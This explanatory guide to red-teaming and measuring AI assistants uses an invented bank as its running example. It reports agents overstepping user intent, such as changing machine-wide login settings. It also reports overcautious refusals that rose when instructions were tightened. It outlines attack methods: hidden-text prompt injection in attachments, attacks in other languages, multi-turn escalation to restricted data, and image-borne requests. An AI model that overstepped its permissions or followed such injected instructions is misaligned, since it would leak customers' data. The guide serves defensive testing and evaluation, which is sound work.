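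Customers can also be harmed when nobody is attacking. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In one example, a user wanted a single restricted account, and the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made it easier to break into. Such harms can arise because an instruction leaves out limits that the user takes for granted, or gives the agent too much freedom.

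The researchers built a program, AutoElicit, to search for these cases. It works as follows:

1. It takes a harmless task and proposes a harm that could plausibly result.
2. It rewords the instruction slightly, keeping it realistic and innocent.
3. It runs the agent and examines what the agent did.
4. It revises the wording and tries again.

For one group of tasks, up to 72.5% of the program's starting instructions eventually led to harmful behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. Ordinary users would encounter such harm far less often, because the program kept rewording each instruction to make harm more likely. But the method uncovers failures that testers looking for malicious users would miss. At the bank, a customer might ask for the lowest possible monthly payment, and the assistant might propose a plan so long that the interest doubles the debt.

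### Manual, automated and mixed testing

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on a website where people try to break language models in puzzle-like challenges. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they used any automation, compared with 47.6% when they relied on manual attacks alone. Automation did best on challenges that called for systematic searching. Manual attackers sometimes did better on challenges that called for a new idea, and in some cases solved them about five times faster.

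The figures probably exaggerate the benefit of automation. People chose their own methods, and those who can write attack software may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also inferred who was using software from the timing and content of messages, and they say they probably misclassified some manual sessions. Pure automation solved 76.9% of challenges and mixed approaches 63.1%, but the mixed group may have had harder challenges, because some people may have turned to software only after failing by hand.

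These puzzles also suited software because each had a definite solution that a computer could check. A computer can just as easily check whether a reply contains the street name of an invented customer, but it will have more trouble judging whether a reply to a grieving widow was cruel.

| Method | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | New attacks, faults peculiar to the bank, harm that takes judgement to recognise | Rare failures that need thousands of attempts | Skilled people's time, and distress for some of them |
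| Automated, from a stored list | Known attacks and their variants | Attacks that nobody has listed, and faults specific to the bank | Cheap per attempt, but people must check the results |
| Automated, with an AI attacker | Variations that experts might not think of | Harms outside the goal it was given | Computing, setting up and checking |
| Mixed | Known attacks at scale, and new ones that people adapt to the system | Whatever neither the people nor the software thought to try | Both kinds of cost, though people can concentrate on the harder cases |

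Automated attempts cost little to run, but people still have to check the results. For example, if software sends the assistant 5,000 letters and flags 4% of the replies as possible failures, a person who spends six minutes on each of the 200 flagged replies will need 20 hours. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans produce many false alarms and wants experts to confirm the results by hand.

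*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of red-teaming methods, reports that attacks from crowd workers can become formulaic and cover little new ground. But software often needs people to get started. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that when no data exists for a subject, experts from different fields must supply the first examples and principles. The bank's debt advisers, for instance, could write thirty realistic letters, and software could produce variations of them.

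Some tools also can't test the parts of an agent that matter most. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* examines PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that sends attacks to a model and scores the replies. PyRIT has no built-in way to run an agent's tools or to check that a system enforces its limits. It could show that the bank's model would approve a $2,000 waiver, but somebody would still have to check whether the waiver goes through.

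The Japanese guide suggests an order for combining the methods. Software first tries a wide range of known attacks on the model, and experts confirm which ones work. The experts then adapt those attacks to the system being tested and try them on the whole application, changing their approach as it responds. The bank might spend days 8 and 9 on the software and leave the other five days to people.

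### Turning a written policy into tests

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how the company's test-writing tool works in four stages, which the bank could apply to its rule about customers in distress:

1. ASSERT expands the rule into a list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours. Staff can edit the list, for example to settle whether "I'm dying of embarrassment" counts as distress.
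2. It writes test letters that vary in ways the bank chooses, such as the language and how openly the customer mentions suicide.
3. It sends the letters to the assistant and records the replies, the tools used and the steps in between.
4. A model judge, which is an AI model that decides whether another system's output broke a rule, gives a verdict on each case. It cites the part of the policy it applied and the action that decided the matter.

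In Microsoft's own trials, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as tests from a comparable in-house method. ASSERT's judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other about 90% of the time. That level of agreement is good enough for a first pass, but the bank should have people read the borderline cases and a sample of the passes. Microsoft also warns that vague policies lead to vague tests, and that invented conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use.

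Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* tries ASSERT on a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The policy required verified authorisation for anyone reading or changing sensitive customers' records. The developers had built a check that worked for deposit accounts. They never connected it to the loan, brokerage and client-record services they added later, so a tester who tried only deposits would have passed the agent.

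Microsoft then compared two fixes on the same 72 test prompts. The original agent broke the policy in 8% of cases. Stronger wording in its instructions reduced this to 6%, and a fixed rule that applied to every service reduced it to zero. This supports putting firm limits in the software around a model, where a prompt can't persuade the model to ignore them.

A second problem could not be fixed by such a simple rule. Some people pressured the agent by claiming authority they did not have, and their requests looked much like legitimate ones. On 120 new cases, stronger instructions and a separate AI filter each stopped all the violations. But the stronger instructions raised the agent's error rate on cases where it should have helped from 27% to 47%, while the filter left it at 27%. A bank that counted only violations would have rated the two fixes equally. These were synthetic tests of a demonstration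 agent, so the percentages are weak evidence about real banks, but any organisation could compare fixes on identical cases in the same way.

### Assessing the impact and recording the finding

Suppose that on day 10 a tester at the invented bank attaches a payslip containing hidden text, and the assistant replies with another invented customer's balance. The tester phones the named contact straight away. On day 17 the team works out what a real attacker could have done with this flaw. The attacker might have got only one balance, or might have used the same method to open every file in the hardship department.

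The written record should let somebody who wasn't there repeat the attack and decide what to do about it. This one follows the Japanese guide's list of contents fairly closely, with a few additions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | Never reveal another customer's data |
| Version tested | The copy made on day 7, with the model version and instructions on file |
| Conditions | Any customer who can attach a document could do this |
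| Route | Hidden text in an attached payslip |
| What happened | The assistant opened a second customer's file and put the balance in its reply |
| Evidence | The letter, reply and log of tool actions, in a restricted folder |
| Repeatability | 7 of 20 attempts, and a second tester reproduced it |
| Why it counts as a failure | The balance belonged to someone other than the writer |
| Did the bank's monitoring notice? | No |
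| Probable cause | The file-lookup tool accepts any customer number |
| Suggested repair | Let the tool open only the writer's own file |
| Severity | Blocks release |
| Owner and deadline | The head of hardship lending, day 30 |

The repeatability entry matters because a language model can respond differently to the same letter each time. A developer who tries the attack once and sees it fail may close the finding as a mistake. To complete the monitoring entry, the testers need help from the bank's security staff. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that Google's red teamers keep a detailed activity log and compare it afterwards with what the defenders detected. The log also lets defenders tell the exercise from a real attack, and protects the testers if anyone questions what they did.

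Under the Japanese guide, the tester writes the first report and checks its facts with the system's managers. The managers then write the final report, which adds the likely effect on the business and possible fixes, and present it to senior management if necessary. Because the managers might soften the findings, the bank should also send the tester's own report to the risk function. Attackers could use either report as a manual, so few people should have the full text.

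### Repairing, retesting and keeping the test

Repairs can come in stages. The bank could stop accepting attachments on day 10, to protect customers in case the live assistant has the same flaw, and change the file-lookup tool by day 25. The testers should then repeat the original attack and try variations, such as hidden text in a bank statement or a letter in Polish, because developers sometimes block only the one example they were shown. The fee-waiver tool may also accept any customer number, just as Microsoft's demonstration agent had a check on one service and none on the others.

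After the repair passes, the attack becomes a regression test, which the bank reruns after every change to check that the failure has not returned. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a free tool for this purpose built on PyRIT. Developers connect it to their agent and write a test for each finding or incident. The test sends the attack, checks which tools the agent used and what changed as a result, and reports a pass or a failure. A failure can automatically block the new version, as with any other software bug. RAMPART's coverage is most mature for prompt injection through documents, emails and similar material.

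Because agents behave unpredictably, RAMPART can run a test many times and require, for example, that the agent act safely in at least 80% of runs. That threshold would be far too low for the bank's privacy rule, because an assistant that leaks data in one run out of ten would still pass a ten-run test about 93% of the time. The bank should treat a single leak as a failure and run the test many more than ten times.

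Microsoft wants the engineers who build an agent to write and run these tests. Those engineers will then run the tests often, and can add one whenever they add a tool. But they may also write tests that their own product passes, and regression tests can only detect kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, so the bank still needs new attacks from people outside the development team.

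### Common ways an exercise goes wrong

Differences between the test copy and the live assistant can distort the results. Security staff sometimes switch off alarms or relax defences for an exercise, which can make the assistant look weaker than it is. If the copy's tools have fewer permissions than the live ones, it will look safer than it is. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings as the live system. After the attacks, somebody has to restore the defences and close the testers' accounts. The Japanese guide lists this as a separate step, and it is easy to forget once everyone is waiting for the report.

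The scope may leave out the riskiest part, often for reasons unrelated to risk. Perhaps the payments department runs the fee-waiver tool and doesn't want testers near it. The team then reports that it found no serious faults, and a director who reads only the summary assumes that this includes the tool. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report untested areas as findings. If the bank did so, the fee-waiver tool would have an entry with an owner and a deadline, and the bank could keep it switched off until somebody tested it.

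An exercise can also come too late to change anything. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always go back to design decisions nobody questioned early enough. Suppose the bank learns two days before launch that the assistant uses a single login with access to every customer's file. Giving it narrower access might take three months, so there will be pressure to add a sentence to its instructions and launch anyway. The team could have caught this by mapping the permissions before anyone built the assistant. At that stage, developers can use Microsoft's other free tool, Clarity, to work through questions about a design and record their decisions and reasons.

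Finally, the repairs may go unchecked. The Japanese guide recommends following up on improvements and retesting where necessary, but under its process the organisation dissolves the red team once management approves the improvement plan. The testers may be working for another client when the repairs are ready, which would leave the developers to judge their own work. The bank should pay for retesting days in the original contract and keep each finding open until someone other than the developer has repeated the attack.

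## Measuring and grading what the red team finds

At the end of an exercise, the bank has a folder of letters, replies and logs. To decide whether to release the assistant, the bank's managers need to know how often it fails, how reliable that figure is, and how much harm each failure could do.

### The attack success rate and its margin of error

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that produce the failure the testers are looking for. Suppose the bank's testers send 200 different letters, each meant to extract another customer's data, and six work. The rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%.

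Another 200 letters of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so the bank should report a range too. The Wilson interval is a standard range that works well when failures are rare. For an observed rate p and n attempts, it is:

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and the bank's interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.6% to 5.4%. This formula is useless when nothing fails, because the interval then shrinks to zero.

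If the assistant leaks nothing in 300 attempts, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, because an assistant with that rate would get through 300 attempts without a leak about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). When there are no leaks, testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak.

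The same arithmetic applies to the bank's bar for distressed customers, which allows three late or missed letters out of 300. An assistant with exactly three failures passes, but the interval for its failure rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. If the bank could not accept a failure rate of nearly 3%, it needs a stricter bar or more test letters.

These ranges account only for chance. They hold only if each attempt is independent and the letters are a fair sample of the attacks the bank is worried about. Testers tend to write several versions of an idea that has worked, and the bank learns less from 200 letters built on ten ideas than from 200 unrelated ones. The 3% is also not the chance that an ordinary letter will cause a leak, since the testers wrote every letter to cause one.

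### What happens when an attacker tries again

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 3%, that chance is about 26% for ten attempts and about 95% for 100. The uncertainty also grows, since the chance for ten attempts would be 13% at the low end of the bank's interval and 48% at the high end.

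This calculation treats all letters as equally dangerous. Suppose one of the six successful letters was the payslip with hidden text, which worked in 7 of 20 attempts when the testers repeated it. If its true success rate is 35%, an attacker who has found that payslip and tries it ten times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank should therefore record the results for each letter as well as the average, which can hide an attack that works reliably when repeated.

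In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Wallach and colleagues at Microsoft show how much this spread matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. Under most settings, the models complied in about 20% of single replies. But as the settings made replies more random, a larger share of requests worked at least once in 49 tries. Randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one try, but it also gave a small chance to some that would otherwise have always failed, and 49 tries were often enough for those to work at least once.

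Repeating questions also exposes failures when nobody is attacking the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only an 85.8% chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. Small differences between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

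The errors in that study clustered, as attacks do. If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would imply only a 70% chance of getting all 16 answers right, but it scored 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions. Still, across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model answered correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures in only one of the four variants. The researchers had picked questions that some model had already got wrong, so models would generally do better on easy questions.

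The bank therefore has reason to vary its letters and repeat each one. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, it could send 200 letters five times each. It should calculate its margin of error from the 200 letters, because five replies to one letter are not five independent pieces of evidence.

### Correcting for a model judge's mistakes

Software can search replies for the planted details of invented customers, but it would miss a reply such as "your wife has already asked us about this debt". The bank might use a model judge to look for leaks like that, though the judge will miss some real violations and flag some acceptable replies. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes.

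Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 300 of 3,000 replies, or 10%. The bank can estimate the true rate as follows:

> corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. If 200 of the 3,000 replies (6.7%) broke the rule, the judge would catch 160 and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 2,800 acceptable replies, which is 140. That makes 300 flagged replies, or 10% of the total, and nearly half of them would be false alarms.

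Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers long used it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It rests on several assumptions:

- People have labelled a sample of replies, and their labels are right. If they disagreed, they settled on one answer by an agreed procedure.
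- The judge makes mistakes on the test replies at the same rates as on the labelled sample.
- The judge does better than chance, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.
- The labelled sample is independent of the test replies, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states for its margin of error.

Lee and colleagues also show whether the uncorrected figure will be too high or too low. For the bank's judge, it is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when the true rate is above that. A well-built assistant should rarely fail, so false alarms will usually make it look worse than it is. Even if no reply broke the rule, this judge would flag about 5% of them. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give a negative rate, which the bank should report as zero with a margin of error.

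That margin can be large. Suppose the bank estimated the judge's accuracy from 100 replies that broke the rule and 100 that did not. The true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 11%, using the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because a small error in it affects thousands of acceptable replies. If people labelled 1,000 acceptable replies instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 4–9%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide which kind of reply needs more labels.

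That is a lot of reading for a single test of 3,000 replies. The bank might do better to have people check all 300 flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. The correction is more useful when the bank will go on to use the judge on tens of thousands of similar replies.

A judge's overall agreement with people can be misleading. If 3% of replies break the rule, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 97% of the time but catch no violations. The bank should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately, including from any supplier that advertises a high rate of agreement.

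Judges can also do much worse on attacks than in the tests used to approve them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with 6,642 human labels of replies to attacks. When the researchers balanced harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations appeared to be the most successful because it produced so many replies that the judge was bound to mark some harmless ones as harmful. The attack came last once the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

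Those results are probably too pessimistic for the bank. The judges and the models under attack were fairly small, openly available models that newer systems have overtaken. People also labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The results are still a good reason for the bank to check a judge on replies its own red team elicits, since a judge that does well on ordinary letters may fail on strange ones.

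### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose a rival provider offers the bank a model with an attack success rate of 1%, compared with 3% for the model that leaked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that there is often little evidence for concluding from such a difference that one model is safer. According to the paper, the comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

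Many comparisons between attacks are invalid because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established rival. They generated 392 replies to each request for their own attack and picked the most promising one, but generated only one reply per request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of working will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The Microsoft researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

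They also tried simply sending each harmful request 50 times, unchanged. On a smaller Llama 2 model set to give very random replies, 83% of requests worked at least once. The best of 17 more sophisticated attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's success may come from repetition.

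The goals and the sample of prompts can also differ. One provider may count any rude reply as a success, while the bank counts only leaks of customer data. Even within one category, testers may choose prompts that are easy or hard to refuse. The Microsoft researchers examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published study and found that some, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, were harmless. Ten of the prompts were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that only one clearly did. A model that answered the other nine might get a very poor score without doing anything wrong.

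Finally, the same judge can make different errors on different systems. In an example from the paper, two systems both fail half the time and the judge grades about 80% of each system's replies correctly, but its errors produce measured failure rates of 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge misses 24% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies. For the second, it misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%.

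Correcting both rates with a single estimate of the judge's accuracy can make this worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model and 1.09 for the other, which is barely better than chance. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's accuracy on one of them, one comparison put the worse model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

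Microsoft accepted the general criticism in its 2026 transparency report, which states that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations by model judges, and that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Chouldechova and Wallach also work for Microsoft, so this is not independent confirmation. But Microsoft uses both methods on its own products, so it had little reason to exaggerate their faults.

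To compare two models fairly, the bank would have to build the assistant on each and send both versions the same letters, the same number of times, under the same rules for success. People would then check the judge's accuracy on each version. The same method works for comparing the assistant before and after a repair, but when there are few leaks, an apparent improvement may be due to chance. Suppose leaks fall from six in 200 attempts to one in 200. If the repair had no effect and each of the seven leaks was equally likely to occur in either round, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eight. The bank can apply its privacy rule without knowing whether the rate has improved, because the rule blocks release for any leak that a second tester can reproduce.

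### Grading how serious a finding is

The attack success rate doesn't say how much a failure matters. A 3% rate would be excellent if the failure were a clumsy sentence and alarming if it were a leaked bank statement. The bank therefore has to grade each finding's severity, and four questions help:

1. How badly could it harm one person?
2. How many people could it affect?
3. Can the bank undo the harm?
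4. How easily could it happen again, by accident or because somebody copied the attack?

Microsoft publishes the scale that it uses for security flaws in its AI systems. It has four levels, as these examples show:

| What an attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to take another user's data or act with that user's privileges, without any user clicking anything | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if a user clicks something | Important |
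| Extract another user's confidential input | Important |
| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Work out whether a public record was in the training data | Low |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It grades flaws that expose data by the data classes in its separate severity scale for online services. Under Microsoft's grading, the bank's payslip attack would be critical because it works without the victim doing anything.

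The scale is less helpful for the bank's other two rules. Microsoft lists self-harm and unequal treatment as content-related issues, which it marks only as in or out of scope for investigation and doesn't rate for severity. It says that context matters, including the depth of the model's response and how the user was interacting with it. If the bank borrowed only the security levels, it would have no grade for an assistant that ignored a suicidal customer, so it has to write that part of the scale itself.

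Consider two findings from the bank's tests. In one, the assistant left a letter that openly mentioned suicide in the general queue overnight. This happened with one of 300 such letters. In the other, the assistant quoted last year's late fee, which is $5 too high, in 60 of 300 replies. The billing system still charged the right amount. Assume that the bank receives 10,000 letters a month, of which 50 openly mention suicide:

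| | Missed mention of suicide | Outdated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.3% (interval 0.1–1.9%) | 20% (interval 16–25%) |
| Worst likely harm to one person | Death | Confusion, or worry about money |
| Number affected | About one customer every six months, but possibly one a month | About 2,000 customers a month |
| Can the bank undo it? | No | Yes, with a corrected letter |
| How easily could it recur? | Without any attack, and the cause is unknown | Without any attack, until someone removes the old policy |
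| Grade | Critical | Moderate |

Multiplying harm by frequency could rank the outdated fee first, just as it ranked the bank's advert writer above the assistant. The bank should start from the worst likely harm to one person, then raise the grade if the failure affects many people or is easy to repeat. A low measured rate should not reduce the grade when the harm is irreversible.

The outdated fee still deserves more than the lowest grade. Each customer suffers little, but 2,000 wrong letters a month will produce complaints, and some people may go without something to cover the extra $5. The grade should also change if new facts emerge. If the testers found that the billing system had been charging the old fee as well, customers would be losing about $10,000 a month in total, and the bank would have to raise the finding to important and arrange refunds.

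Someone outside the lending department should assign the grades, because the grades determine who hears about a finding and how quickly. It helps if two people grade each finding separately and write down their reasons before comparing. If one calls the missed letter critical and the other calls it moderate because it happened only once, they have probably found a gap in the scale, and the bank can fix the wording before the next exercise.

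## What red teams have found in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish what their red teams find, partly because the details would help attackers. Some of the fullest public evidence on business applications comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 firms that test it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the pilot in the first half of 2025.

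The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and almost all were already in use. The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. Only seven applications faced red teamers who were trying to make them fail. The other testers relied on old records, prepared questions or simulated users. Most ran a few hundred tests, and many projects took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or making suitable test data.

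The organisers did not ask to see the results, and most participants kept theirs confidential. Standard Chartered, for example, had the consultancy PwC test a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) records that PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100. Neither published its findings about the tool. The firms that did the testing also sell it as a service, and one aim of the pilot was to help build a market for it. The case studies are therefore good evidence of the kinds of failure testers find, but not of how common those failures are.

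A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) explains that each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The organisers accept only applications that will teach them something new, so the sample leans towards unusual systems. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 studies from the sandbox and 17 from the pilot.

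### Safeguards that weaken in another language

One deployer in the pilot was an unnamed manufacturer whose staff use a chatbot to look up product specifications in English and Chinese. The testing firm Vulcan sent the chatbot more than 1,600 test messages, about half in each language. Attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in English, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025). In one attack, the tester asked the chatbot to complete a line of computer code that would reveal sales commissions. The chatbot refused the English request. When the tester repeated it in Chinese, the chatbot listed the rates and asked the user to keep them confidential.

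The study doesn't give either success rate, so "nearly twice" could mean 2% versus 1% or 60% versus 30%. A model judge failed any reply that went along with the attacker's aim, so an invented commission rate would have counted as a leak. The comparison between languages is still useful because the same judge graded both.

Vulcan later tested Jingjai, an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for staff at the technology arm of a Thai bank. Vulcan ran 1,276 tests, combining 11 threats with 29 attack techniques in four forms of language. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in Thai written in the Roman alphabet succeeded less often, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand them. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have mistaken this for good security. The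 bank in the running example should check that its assistant can answer ordinary letters in Polish before it treats failed attacks in Polish as a sign of security.

Jingjai also named the "best" Thai shares to buy when a tester asked it, in Thai, to write a fortune-cookie message. The bank had meant it to give facts without advice. The assistant handled widely known sensitive subjects well, such as the law against insulting the monarchy, but showed bias against people from rural Thailand. Vulcan found that bias with test cases written for the purpose, and tests based on a general list of forbidden topics would probably have missed it.

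IMDA has published actual success rates, though for simulated applications. In January 2026 it brought more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries to Singapore and gave them three hours to extract hidden phrases from seven applications, first built in English and then adapted to 12 regional languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that worked:

| Method of attack | English | Regional languages |
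|---|---|---|
| Hiding the aim behind wording, dialect or another language | 48% | 59% |
| Asking for the phrase in an encoded or altered form | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The gap is clearest for encoded requests. Appeals to authority and custom worked better in English, so the results don't show that English is always safer. The puzzles were identical in both halves, so a red teamer who had solved one could reuse the idea. The applications also ran on two fairly small, openly available models, so a company with a stronger model and better filters should expect lower rates.

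### Failures that a single question doesn't reveal

The property group City Developments has a chatbot that answers managers' questions about its business. Each manager is allowed to see only certain kinds of data, such as property or hotel figures. The consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts and four kinds of data to test whether the chatbot enforced these limits.

The chatbot generally resisted direct attacks. It also refused an indirect question about restricted data at the start of a conversation, but it answered the same question when the tester asked several legitimate questions first. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* notes that neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough alone. Testers who sent only single messages would have passed the system. A tester at the invented bank could use the same method by asking three routine questions about a customer's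 own loan before asking about the spouse's.

Knovel also asked the chatbot for the same figure in different words. For one property, the chatbot gave the average time left on the leases as 0.02 years in one reply and 0.0177 in another, a bigger difference than the company would accept as rounding. In other cases, it replied "unknown" although the database held the answer.

Checking only final answers can miss errors in the facts behind them. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to read colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommend when each patient should have another examination. The testing firm SoftServe compared the application's output on about 100 anonymised sets of reports with answers prepared by medical experts. It checked the recommendation and eight facts behind it, such as the number and size of polyps.

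AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) reports that an application that summarises medical reports sometimes made the right recommendation after extracting a fact wrongly. This can happen when several findings each lead to the same recommendation. For a patient with only one of those findings, the same mistake would produce the wrong advice. The whole project took about 30 hours and found this potentially serious fault without anyone attacking the application. The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential and acknowledged that 100 records could not cover the variety of real reports.

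Testers can make such checks only if they can see inside the application. AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* describes testers of a media-analysis tool who worked entirely from outside. When the tool returned a refusal or a blank, they could not always tell whether the model, the surrounding software or a safety filter had caused it. A developer who doesn't know the cause may fix the wrong part.

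### What it means when an application passes

CheckMate, a volunteer group, runs a WhatsApp service to which people forward messages they suspect are scams. An AI agent searches the web, scans links and writes a short verdict. The testing firm Advai tried to make the agent approve scams, produce harmful text or stop responding. It started with 450 ready-made prompts, had experts write another 386, and then had language models generate 380 variations, which it sent as 1,112 queries.

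AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that the fact-checking service resisted a variety of attacks, and credits its design more than the choice of model. Users can't hold a long conversation with the service, the range of possible replies is narrow, and a separate step reviews inputs and outputs. Ready-made prompts were a poor predictor of how well the whole system would resist attacks. Of the 137 hours spent in total, Advai's staff spent 115 judging results by hand. The study gives no success rates, so outsiders can't check how strong the resistance was.

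An organisation may have thousands of test results and still not know what counts as a pass. The testing firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to AskMax, Changi Airport's public chatbot. A model judge scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information, and counted 3 or more as a failure. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) explains that there was no accepted threshold for a public chatbot, so the airport judged the results against its own expectations. A second firm, Guardrails AI, ran about 100 simulated conversations on each topic to look for invented facts and toxic language. It also checked whether the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Without this check, the airport could have improved the chatbot's safety score by making it refuse so many questions that it was no longer useful.

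Firms that sell testing can also overstate what a clean result proves. In an essay in the pilot's main report, the co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts will catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. If attempts are independent, that level of confidence requires about 92,000 prompts, and testers who used 10,000 would miss the failure 37% of the time.

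The company behind SAVOS, an agent that interviews job candidates, took a stricter approach. Its testing firm, Asenion, stopped testing a risk as soon as one attack succeeded and treated that risk as high. If no attack succeeded, it kept testing until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%, which takes about 300 attempts. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes the method but not the results. The method suits a decision about whether to release a system, but stopping at the first success doesn't give a reliable failure rate to compare with a later version.

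AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted common standards so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Until such standards exist, a deployer should treat a pass as one firm's judgement under one set of tests.

### Microsoft's first hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft published in January 2025, covers a much larger set of systems in less detail. By October 2024, the company's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. The researchers concluded that attackers seldom need advanced mathematics to break a system, because simple methods often work. In one case, a model refused a malicious request sent as ordinary text but complied when the red team wrote the same request on an image.

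Some of the faults had little to do with AI. One application used an outdated component to process videos, and an attacker could upload a specially made file that made the company's server send requests into its internal network. Testers who only typed messages to the model would not have found this flaw.

The researchers also warned that running a benchmark can't replace red teaming, because a standard set of questions can't anticipate new kinds of harm. They wanted people to judge matters such as how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. They drew these lessons from experience and illustrated them with five chosen cases. The paper doesn't give the number of failures found or the share that product teams repaired.

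Microsoft later reported just over 100 operations in 2025, more than the total it had reported for the whole period up to October 2024. Like the company's count of reviews, this figure measures only the amount of activity.

### Public competitions against AI agents

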